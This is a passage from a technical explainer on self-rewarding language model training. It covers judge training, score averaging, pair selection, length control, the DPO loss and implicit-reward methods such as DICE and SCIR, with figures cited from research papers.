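The choice between a base and an instruction-tuned starting model may matter less for judging alone. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained both versions of Qwen2.5 32B to pick the better of two answers.

Yu and colleagues trained their model in two stages. First, the model learned to imitate judgements written by GPT-4o. They kept a judgement only if GPT-4o picked the right answer whichever of the two came first, and they balanced the set so that the better answer was as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one. The second stage used the questions that GPT-4o had got wrong or judged inconsistently, the kind of hard case that Yuan and colleagues' filter discarded. The model judged each of these questions several times, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer its correct judgements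 to its mistaken ones.

Each stage used about 20,000 examples. The results are from RewardBench, a test in which the judge has to pick the better of two answers:

| Version of Qwen2.5 32B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, no added training | 87.0% |
| Base, first stage only | 87.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, second stage only | 91.8% |
| Base, both stages | 92.7% |

After the first stage, the base model matched the version its developers had already tuned. The second stage raised both models' scores by about five points, leaving them within a point of each other.

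The finished judge also did about as well as the instruction-tuned Qwen on seven general tests, averaging 83.4 against 83.1. Yu and colleagues credit the judging data, since judging requires a model to analyse answers step by step. But about a fifth of the training data was ordinary chat from their own collection, and they report no run without it. Still, the result fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to judge without losing its ability to answer.

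They also used the judge to label preference pairs for a different model. That model's score on AlignBench, a Chinese test of chat ability marked out of ten, rose from 7.20 to 7.60 with the judge's labels and to 7.40 with GPT-4o's.

None of this was self-rewarding training, because the judge stayed fixed while another model learned from it. The judge also compared answers in pairs, whereas the original self-rewarding loop depends on scoring answers one at a time. Yu and colleagues list that kind of scoring among the tasks where the judge's precision is still inconsistent.

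### Cheaper judge training

Forty thousand examples may be far more than a judge needs. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) began with 707. They selected these from 10,000 preference pairs by keeping those that a judge had got wrong at least once in three attempts, then removing near-duplicates and doubtful labels. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the judgements, and they kept only the short explanation at the end of each. Training on these examples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on RewardBench from 68.8% to 76.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 77.5% to 80.0%.

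The untrained Llama model got 68.8% of pairs right when it gave its verdict immediately, but only 58.8% when it had to reason first. Reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen. Llama's drop matters for self-rewarding training because the judge prompt asks for a justification before the score. A small model that grades badly might therefore do better without the justification, or after training on a few hundred good examples of justifications.

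More data doesn't reliably help either. When Huang and colleagues added a larger preference set, HelpSteer2, and trained Llama on verdicts without reasons, its accuracy fell to 54.6%. With reasons included, it reached 74.8%. Qwen, however, did better without reasons.

Narrow yes-or-no questions seem to be easier to teach. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to judge answers on six criteria, such as whether an answer was correct or whether it contained a hallucination. Training on ordinary labelled answers raised its average F1 from 74.5 to 87.9 out of 100. They then had one DeepSeek model rewrite each answer just enough to reverse the verdict, and another check the result. Also training the judge to tell the two versions apart raised its F1 to 90.4. The best model without this training,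 Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6, but it had seen no labelled examples for these criteria.

Like Yuan and colleagues, they had the student write its own justifications and kept those that led to the right verdict. When the student couldn't reach the right verdict, they used a stronger model's justification so that the hard cases weren't dropped. But each criterion had its own small set of added parameters, which produced six specialised judges, and a self-rewarding loop needs one model that can weigh all the criteria together.

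Small base models already have some ability to judge answers. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) put a few examples in the prompt of Qwen3-4B-Base and had it predict how GPT-5.4 would score its answers, from 0 to 9 on five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The predictions were well above chance. They then trained the model on 160 different examples, used repeatedly. One phase rewarded both good answers and accurate predictions, and the other trained only the predicted scores. They included more of the rare very high and very low scores, for a similar reason that Yuan and colleagues thinned out the 4s. The average prediction error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points, and the answers got no worse. They replicated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Base.

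This is encouraging for small starting models, but it doesn't address two of the loop's main difficulties. The measurements cover only replies with readable scores, so they don't measure how often the model broke the format. A model can also predict scores fairly well across different requests without being able to rank several answers to the same one. For example, it might correctly predict that its recipes will score higher than its algebra answers, but be unable to pick the best of four answers to one recipe request.

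Most of these methods need a stronger model to write or check the judgements. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human annotators' one- or two-sentence explanations of their preferences. The model first judges a pair of answers without seeing the explanation. The same model then serves as the teacher, with the explanation added to its prompt, and training moves the first judgement closer to what the model would produce with the explanation.

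On subjective requests, the resulting Qwen3 judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right. Hong and colleagues argue that judges of open-ended answers often go wrong in choosing what to look for, and that training on verdicts alone does little to teach them this. In a sample of judgements, the passages that named and defined the criteria made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the training signal. Many preference datasets already include explanations of the verdicts, because annotators usually have to justify their choices.

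## Running one round: sampling, scoring, choosing pairs and training

Once a model can answer requests and judge the answers, it can begin training on its own scores. Yuan and colleagues ran each round in five steps:

1. Write new requests. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which stayed fixed throughout, did this by few-shot prompting: its prompt contained eight example requests, and it continued the list. Six examples came from the seed answer data and two from requests that a model had already written. Filters then removed requests that had an unsuitable length, contained certain keywords or closely resembled existing ones. The researchers generated this pool in advance to save time.
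2. Sample four answers to each request from the student model, with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero the model always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it chooses in proportion to its own probabilities. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable words that together cover 90% of the probability. With these settings the answers can differ without drifting into nonsense.
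3. Have the student score each answer three times with the judge prompt, and average the scores. It samples its judgements with the same settings, so the score can change from one attempt to the next, and averaging reduces this variation.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and discard the request if their scores are equal. The judge is least likely to have the order wrong when the scores are far apart, and equal scores give no order at all.
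5. Train the student on the pairs with DPO. The learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the parameters, fell from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, and each adjustment used 16 pairs. After every 200 adjustments the researchers saved a copy of the model, and Claude 2 compared its answers to 253 validation requests with those of the previous copy. This let them stop before further training made the answers worse.

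The student wrote and scored every answer, but Llama 2-Chat supplied the requests, and Claude 2's comparisons determined when training stopped. To test whether the student could write the requests itself, Yuan and colleagues gave each version of it 30 prompts with examples. They inspected the outputs themselves and found that it produced new requests every time. After self-scored training, it often answered the requests too, so a script would have to cut off the extra text. The researchers say that in a real system the requests should ideally come from users.

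### The recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* kept these steps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but sampled much more:

| Setting | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each request | 4 | 7 |
| Temperature and top-p | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.8 and 0.95 |
| Judgements of each answer | 3 | 11 |
| Judgements per request | 12 | 77 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
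| Pairs per adjustment | 16 | 32 |

Each round used 5,000 requests from the original experiment's pool and produced 35,000 answers and about 385,000 judgements. A script searched each judgement for a score and dropped those with no readable score or one outside the five-point scale. Each answer's remaining scores were then averaged, so the loop no longer lost an answer because of one badly formatted judgement.

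This many attempts is practical with a small student model. The computation needed to write a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so 77 judgements from an 8-billion-parameter model take about a quarter less computation than 12 of the same length from a 70-billion-parameter model.

It isn't clear that the smaller model needed 11 judgements. The researchers chose that number because it worked best in early experiments, where larger numbers gave similar or worse agreement with human judgements. They report no training run with three judgements, so we can't tell from the two recipes whether extra judging makes up for a smaller model.

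### What averaging can fix

A simple model shows how much averaging might help. (It is an illustration and not a measurement of any real judge.) Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $q$. Each score equals the true quality plus a random error, which is also normal and has standard deviation $e$. If the errors are independent and the judge averages $n$ scores per answer, the chance that it puts two random answers in the right order is

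$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{q\sqrt{n}}{e}\right)$$

A judge that orders 60% of random pairs correctly when it scores each response once has $q/e$ of about 0.325, so its errors are about three times as large as the real differences in quality. Averaging three independent judgements of each response raises its accuracy to about 66%, and averaging 11 raises it to 76%.

Now suppose that a quarter of the error variance comes from a fixed taste, such as a taste for long answers, that has nothing to do with quality. It affects every judgement of the same answer equally, so averaging can't remove it:

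| Judgements averaged | All errors independent | A quarter of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 66% | 64% |
| 11 | 76% | 67% |
| No limit | 100% | 68% |

Because the judgements reflect shared preferences, 11 of them are barely better than three independent ones, and adding more gains almost nothing. This may be why using more than 11 didn't help Llama 3 8B.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often real judges make the same mistakes. They had five small open models, each with two different prompts, pick the better answer in 1,133 pairs where the right choice was known. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. If $c$ is that correlation, $n$ judges are worth about

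$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent ones, so these ten were worth only 3.5. The same formula applies to the illustration above, where $c$ is 0.25 and 11 judgements are worth 3.1.

Repeated judgements from one model probably overlap more than this. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. More accurate judges can still make correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies, each right on 91–93% of pairs, had an average error correlation of 0.56.

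Sometimes a judge's scores contain almost no random error for averaging to reduce. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of answers the same score all three times, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%, so averaging left those scores unchanged. The models still agreed poorly with the nine human annotators. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because the annotators agreed closely with one another (an average correlation of 0.97).

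Other judges do give the same answer different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* sampled ten scores per answer at a temperature of 0.7, the setting in the original recipe, and found that they changed with the random seed. The better answers often scored above 8 out of 10 and the worse ones only slightly lower, so small changes could reverse the order. Whether repeated judging is worth the extra compute therefore depends on the model, and scoring a few dozen answers several times would test this with little compute.

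### Ties and coarse scores

Averaging also makes ties less likely. A single whole-number score from 0 to 5 has six possible values, an average of three scores has 16, and an average of 11 has 56. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists frequent ties as a weakness of the five-point scale and describes careful averaging as necessary to distinguish answers of similar quality.

An answer scored 4, 4 and 5 ranks above one scored 4, 4 and 4 because of a single judgement, which may be due to chance. The original rule discards only exact ties. With 11 judgements, exact ties become rare, so the training data can fill up with pairs whose order is little better than a guess.

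A coarse score also discards information in the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most probable score is 4 for both, but the expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, used expected scores to make judges more consistent. They had the judge score each answer on a 100-point scale, calculated the expected score from the probabilities it assigned to the scores, and converted the result back to the original scale. They then checked whether the ranking by score conflicted with the same judge's verdict when it was given both answers together. The two conflicted if they gave different winners, or if only one gave a tie.

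| Judge | Conflicts with a single score out of 5 | Conflicts with the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

The finer scale and the expected score each reduced conflicts on their own, and using both worked best. The baseline used one score per answer, so these results don't show whether the method beats an average of 11 sampled scores. Fewer conflicts also don't prove that the judge is right, since a judge that strongly favors longer answers could do so consistently in both kinds of test.

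Larger Llama models had fewer conflicts, but size wasn't the only influence. Gemma 2 9B had fewer conflicts than Gemma 2 27B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on reasoning, had conflicts in 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary instruction-tuned version. *TrustJudge* suggests that training on mathematics may have damaged the distilled model's ability to judge.

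The finer scores also helped in DPO training. The training set covered 5,000 questions, and the results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model and scores used to choose pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before DPO | 11.2% | 8.0% |
| ...5-point scores | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| ...expected scores on 100 points | 20.5% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B before DPO | 11.9% | 8.1% |
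| ...5-point scores | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| ...expected scores on 100 points | 18.5% | 18.8% |

Most of the gain came from DPO, and the finer scores added 1.4 and 1.7 points to the length-controlled win rates. The paper's text lists 16.21 points as Llama's gain from finer scores over the five-point baseline, but that is the raw gain over the model before DPO. Several models wrote the answers in this experiment, so it wasn't a self-rewarding loop.

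A separate study suggests that when a judge model gives two answers the same score, the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores often still favor the better answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score answers from 1 to 9 without writing a justification. When they used only the most probable score, Llama 3.1 8B tied 35% of pairs and GPT-4o tied 17%. On those tied pairs, the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, picked the better answer about 70% of the time.

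Using the expected score instead of the most probable one helps less when the model writes a justification before scoring, as it does in self-rewarding training. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench by 7.1 points without a justification but only 3.1 points with one. Once the model has explained its view of an answer, it often puts nearly all the probability on one score. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one justification per answer. The self-rewarding recipes sample several, which may restore some of the lost variety in scores, but the study didn't test that.

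### Choosing two answers from the set

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers has also become common outside self-rewarding training. *BEACON* (2025), for instance, describes a method that scores 16 answers to each prompt with a separate reward model, pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and drops the prompt if all the scores are identical.

Sampling more answers gives the model more chances to write a very good one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO gives no direct signal to make a high-quality answer more probable if that answer never appears in the training pairs. So a round can do little to reinforce a good answer that the model could have written but didn't sample.

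But the rule works less well when the sample gets large. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models with a fixed external reward model. Five answers per request gave good results. As the number rose towards 200, performance fluctuated or fell, and the decline was clearest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Rejecting the very worst of the 200 answers seems to be the problem. Xiao and colleagues got the best results when they rejected an answer about two standard deviations below the average score. Pairing it with a preferred answer two standard deviations above the average gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best and worst answers. Training on those extremes also produced the lowest training loss, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst answers may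 be so easy to tell apart from good ones that the model learns little from them.

This is less of a concern with four or seven answers. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of four is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, the lowest of seven about 1.4, and the lowest of 200 about 2.7.

Pairs with similar scores did much worse. When the two answers scored one and two standard deviations above the average, the same model's win rate was only 34.6%. This is a reason to discard near-ties as well as exact ones. *TrustJudge* similarly recommends treating scores within a small tolerance of each other as equal.

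### Controlling answer length

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counters the judge's bias toward long answers when choosing each pair. It uses the shortest answer that scores close to the top as the preferred answer, and the longest that scores close to the bottom as the rejected one.

A parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets what counts as close. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores for a request, the rule is:

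- Prefer the shortest answer with a score of at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$.
- Reject the longest answer with a score of at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$.

Here are seven invented answers to one request:

| Answer | Average score | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,900 |
| B | 4.5 | 1,700 |
| C | 4.0 | 1,200 |
| D | 3.6 | 1,500 |
| E | 3.2 | 2,600 |
| F | 2.7 | 1,900 |
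| G | 2.6 | 800 |

With $\rho=0$, the rule selects by score alone, with A as the better answer and G as the worse, which teaches the model that a 2,900-character answer is better than an 800-character one. With $\rho=0.1$, the upper limit is 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 4.4 and the lower limit is 2.8. A and B qualify for the top group and F and G for the bottom group, so the rule selects B as the better answer and F as the worse. The better answer is then slightly shorter than the worse one, and the score gap shrinks only from 2.0 to 1.8.

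With $\rho=0.4$, the limits are 3.8 and 3.4, and the rule selects C over E. This strongly favours short answers, but the gap between their scores falls to 0.8, so the judge is more likely to have ranked them wrongly. When $\rho$ is above 0.5, the two groups overlap, and the rule could select an answer with a lower score than the one it rejects.

The researchers compared several settings in the fourth round of self-rewarding training, each time starting from the same third-round model:

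| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho=0$ | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| $\rho=0.3$ | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Filter on answers over 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 made answers 12% shorter. The length-controlled win rate rose by only about one point, while the raw win rate, which is biased towards long answers, fell by four. Filtering out long answers instead lowered both win rates.

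The label "length-controlled" slightly overstates how much this run controlled length. The first three rounds all used $\rho=0$, and their only restriction on length was a first-round filter that removed pairs whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters. The length-control rule can therefore account for little of the improvement before the fourth round.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked out

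Training needs a number that shows how badly the model currently fits a pair, called the loss, and it adjusts the parameters to make that number smaller. For one pair, the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w)-d(y_l)]\big),\qquad d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbols mean:

- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the answer marked better and $y_l$ the answer marked worse.
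- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen reference copy gives to the same answer.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may move from the reference.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
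- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The quantity $d(y)$ compares the model with its earlier self. It equals the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, hence the name log-ratio. It is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less so. (Multiplied by $\beta$, it is also the implicit reward that some methods use in place of a judge prompt.)

In the wine-stain pair introduced at the start, the ordered steps are the better answer and the chemistry lesson is the worse one. Before the first adjustment, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the loss for this and every other pair starts at $-\log 0.5=0.693$.

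Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the ordered steps and −3 for the chemistry lesson. The ordered steps are now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the chemistry lesson is about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta=0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. The loss has fallen because training has made the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

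If the judge had marked the chemistry lesson as the better answer, the same model would have a loss of $-\log\sigma(-0.5)=0.974$. Training would then reduce the loss by making the chemistry lesson more probable and the ordered steps less probable, because the formula uses the judge's choice whether or not it is correct.

| Situation | Number inside $\sigma$ | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
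| Start of training | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After some training, label correct | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| After some training, label reversed | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

The last column comes from the formula for the adjustment. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the number inside $\sigma$ in the loss, so pairs that the model ranks against the label get more weight. When the labels are right, this concentrates training on the model's mistakes. But when a label is wrong and the model has the pair in the right order, the pair gets about 1.6 times the weight it would have with the correct label.

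The value of $\beta$ affects how soon the training updates weaken. With $\beta=1$, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 would already bring the loss down to 0.007, so further training on this pair would change the model little. With $\beta=0.1$, the same log-ratios leave much more loss to reduce, so the model can move further from the reference before the updates weaken.

A few random mistakes in the labels mainly slow training down. Every pair has the same weight at the start, so if eight labels in ten are right and the pairs are otherwise alike, the two wrong labels cancel two of the right ones, and the update is roughly six tenths as strong as with correct labels. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out. You can't detect it from a low loss either, because a model that has fully learned the wrong order has the same low loss as one that has learned the right order from correct labels.

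### Correcting doubtful labels

Some newer versions of DPO are designed to limit the damage from bad labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as possibly correct, reversed or tied. The method starts with ordinary DPO, then checks how far the model's changes in probability agree with each label. It keeps the pair as it is when they agree strongly, shifts weight towards the opposite label when they disagree strongly, and discourages the model from separating the answers much when the evidence is weak.

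Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The results varied. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, for example, the method won 57.7% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 42.5% on MT-Bench.

In a self-rewarding loop, this kind of correction would rely on the same model that produced the labels, so it might catch accidental mistakes but confirm labels that reflect a consistent bias toward longer responses. Cho and colleagues ran their main experiments on an existing preference dataset, so those experiments don't show how the method would work on labels the model produced itself.

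### Training only on the top-scored answers

DPO needs pairs of answers, one better and one worse. A simpler method would be to keep only the highest-scoring answers and train the model to imitate them, as in its earlier training on the seed answers.

Yuan and colleagues expanded the seed data with 11,254 answers that the model had scored 5 out of 5, and adjusted how heavily these new examples counted. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the answer-tuned baseline and lost 30%, so the extra examples brought no gain. One round of DPO on only 3,964 pairs won 49.2% and lost 14.5% against the same baseline.

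The paper doesn't explain the difference, but there are two likely reasons. First, the model already tends to write the answers it would be imitating, so imitating them teaches it little, whereas a pair also shows it what to avoid. Second, keeping only answers that score 5 favours easy requests. An easy request may supply four examples and a hard one none, even though a pair from the hard request could still teach the model to prefer an answer scored 3 to one scored 1.

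The result doesn't rule out imitation in general. Yuan and colleagues say only that they couldn't find a configuration that helped, and the judge that chose the answers to imitate gave high scores too freely. A stricter judge might have picked better examples.

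## Ways to score answers when the model judges poorly

If neither a new judge prompt nor training on judging examples makes the student a usable judge, the loop can use scores from another source, because DPO only requires a label for which of two answers is better. Researchers have ranked answers using sources such as the student's own probabilities, the constraints written into a request, and separate reward models. These methods reduce or remove the need for the student to follow a judge prompt, but each has other requirements.

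### Deriving a reward from DPO

If a model has been trained with DPO, its probabilities already imply a ranking of answers. Each answer's score, called the implicit reward, measures how much more probable training has made that answer.

Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the aim of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward without moving far from the reference model. In the notation of the DPO loss, with $r(x,y)$ as the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, the best model $\pi^*$ is the one that maximises

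$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first average is the reward and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

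Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the multiplied probabilities, and dividing by it makes the new ones add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the request, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's for the same request, leaving $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios.

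Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the wine-stain request has only two possible answers and that $\beta=1$:

| | "Blot the stain" and nothing more | Ordered steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 |
| Probability under the reference | 80% | 20% |
| Multiplied by $e^{r}$ | 0.800 | 0.544 |
| Divided by $Z=1.344$ (new probability) | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Log-ratio of new to old | −0.295 | +0.705 |

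The log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. Each is below the true reward by $\log Z$, which is 0.295. The trained model would still write the blotting answer more often, so ranking the answers by probability alone would pick the wrong one.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward that fits the standard model of preferences has an equivalent log-ratio that ranks the answers to each request identically. In practice the ranking is only approximate, because training doesn't reach the ideal solution and the preference labels contain mistakes. Scores for different requests aren't comparable, but the loop never needs to compare them.

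### DICE, a loop that runs on implicit rewards

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a self-rewarding loop this way, called DICE, in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They started from Zephyr 7B, which is based on Mistral 7B, and a version of Llama 3 8B. Both had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues describe this as human preference data, although GPT-4 supplied the ratings.

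Each round of DICE has six steps:

1. Sample 16 answers to each request from the current model. The requests come from a subset of about 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs.
2. Compute each answer's implicit reward by comparing the current model with the model it was before its latest DPO training.
3. Subtract a penalty for every character in the answer.
4. Pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.
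5. Mix in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs, which the paper calls experience replay.
6. Run DPO on 9,600 pairs, with the current model as the new reference.

The next round compares the new model with the one it replaced, so the scorer changes every round, as in the original loop. Scoring takes little compute because the two models only have to process each answer, whereas a prompted judge has to generate a justification for each one.

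The length penalty was essential. Without it, the preferred answers in Zephyr's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues searched for the penalty that brought this gap closest to zero. At 0.023 per character, the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones. With this penalty and no replay, one round of training raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.69% to 18.88%. Without the penalty, the model reached only 13.32%. With double the penalty, it reached 14.40%, and its answers averaged 876 characters instead of 2,109.

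Replay, which mixes old pairs with new ones, is meant to stop the model from reinforcing its own mistakes, but the evidence for it is weaker. Zephyr did best when half the pairs were old, scoring 20.71% against 18.88% with no replay. When a quarter were old, it scored 17.87%, worse than with none. Llama 3 did best when a tenth were old, but this added only 0.6 points.

Chen and colleagues also ran the loop with the original additive judge prompt. These are the length-controlled win rates:

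| Model | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69% | 18.20% |
| Judge prompt, one round | 15.36% | 20.30% |
| Judge prompt, two rounds | 14.14% | 21.80% |
| DICE, one round | 19.03% | 25.08% |
| DICE, two rounds | 20.71% | 27.55% |

DICE gained 8.02 and 9.35 points over two rounds, though a third round lost most of that. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. With more DPO on only the old pairs, Zephyr reached 13.40% and then fell to 4.96%.

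The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge prompt. Chen and colleagues gave their models no judging examples, saying the models could already follow the judge prompt well, and they don't report how accurate the resulting scores were. The prompted runs also had no replay. The lack of replay can't explain the whole gap, because DICE without replay still beat the judge prompt on Zephyr. But the raw win rates after one round on Zephyr were almost equal, at 17.81% for the judge prompt and 17.67% for DICE, so much of DICE's advantage there probably came from controlling length. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge prompt may also have done worse on Llama 3 because whole-number scores from 0 to 5 are too coarse to separate answers that are all fairly good.

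The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's labels on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. A conventional reward model trained from the same starting point on the same 60,000 pairs matched 62.4%, and an outside reward model trained on 555,000 pairs matched 65.6%.

Other research has found the reverse. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) report that DPO's implicit reward fits its training data about as well as a separate reward model does but generalises less well to new data, especially data of a different kind. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also treats weaker generalisation as a common problem and tries to explain it. The conflicting results are compatible if the implicit reward is good at ranking the sort of answers its own model writes and worse at ranking others. A self-rewarding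 loop mostly needs to rank its own model's answers, but the risk of poor rankings grows if the requests or answers become less like those in the original preference data.

With DICE, a model doesn't need to follow a judge prompt, but it must already have been trained on someone else's preferences. Chen and colleagues warn that the process can collapse if this earlier training was poor. Yuan and colleagues' starting model wouldn't qualify, because it had been trained on a few thousand examples without DPO.

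### Agreement between two internal scores

A model with some ability to judge can score an answer in two ways, with the judge prompt or with the implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two agree during three rounds of the ordinary prompted loop on Mistral 7B. On newly written pairs, the two scores disagreed on which answer was better 50% of the time in the first round and 52% in the third.

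Disagreeing about half the time is roughly the worst two scorers could plausibly do, because random scores will disagree with any other scorer's half the time, however good that scorer is. The judge prompt's scores appear to have been close to random, since they favored the right answer on RewardBench only about 50% of the time, even with ties excluded. With the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, the figure was about 60%.

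Zhou and colleagues' method, SCIR, trains the model's judge score and implicit reward to agree, and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. For each request, it picks two of the model's answers at random and prompts the model to judge which is better. The training script reads the probability of each possible verdict without having the model write anything, and averages it over two wordings and both orders of the answers. The implicit reward, calculated by comparison with the base Mistral 7B, gives a second probability.

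Suppose the judge prompt gives answer A an 80% chance of being better and the implicit reward gives it 45%. The two scores favour different answers, so the method leaves the pair out of DPO at that step. But 80% is above the confidence threshold of 70%, so a separate loss term pushes the implicit reward towards 80%. Another term rewards predictions far from 50%, because otherwise the two scores could agree by both settling there. The model relabels each pair at every training step, using its latest parameters.

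The filter doesn't block every pair that fails the agreement test. When the judge is confident, the model can still train on such a pair, because pushing the implicit reward towards A means making A more probable relative to B, which is what DPO would have done.

These are the length-controlled win rates for Mistral 7B, with 4,000 requests in each round:

| Scores used to choose pairs | Start | After one round | After three rounds |
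|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prompt | 10.65% | 12.58% | 10.74% |
| Implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 14.15% |
| Outside reward model (Skywork) | 10.18% | 12.09% | 15.91% |
| SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 24.92% |

With the instruction-tuned Mistral, SCIR's score rose from 22.06% to 35.02%, while the judge prompt's score rose from 23.52% to 24.01%. SCIR's answers on the first model also doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941 characters, but the length-controlled score should mostly correct for this.

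To prepare judging examples for the prompted baseline, Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3 70B Instruct score pairs of answers from Open Assistant and kept the pairs where it scored the preferred answer higher. The baseline learned to judge from a model ten times its size but still judged no better than chance. SCIR's own judging examples came from 500 Open Assistant preference pairs, each written in four forms.

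In the implicit-reward row, the starting model had no preference training, so the first round's log-ratio could only measure changes from training the model to imitate example answers. That round brought no gain. The model improved later, after some DPO, which fits DICE's explicit requirement.

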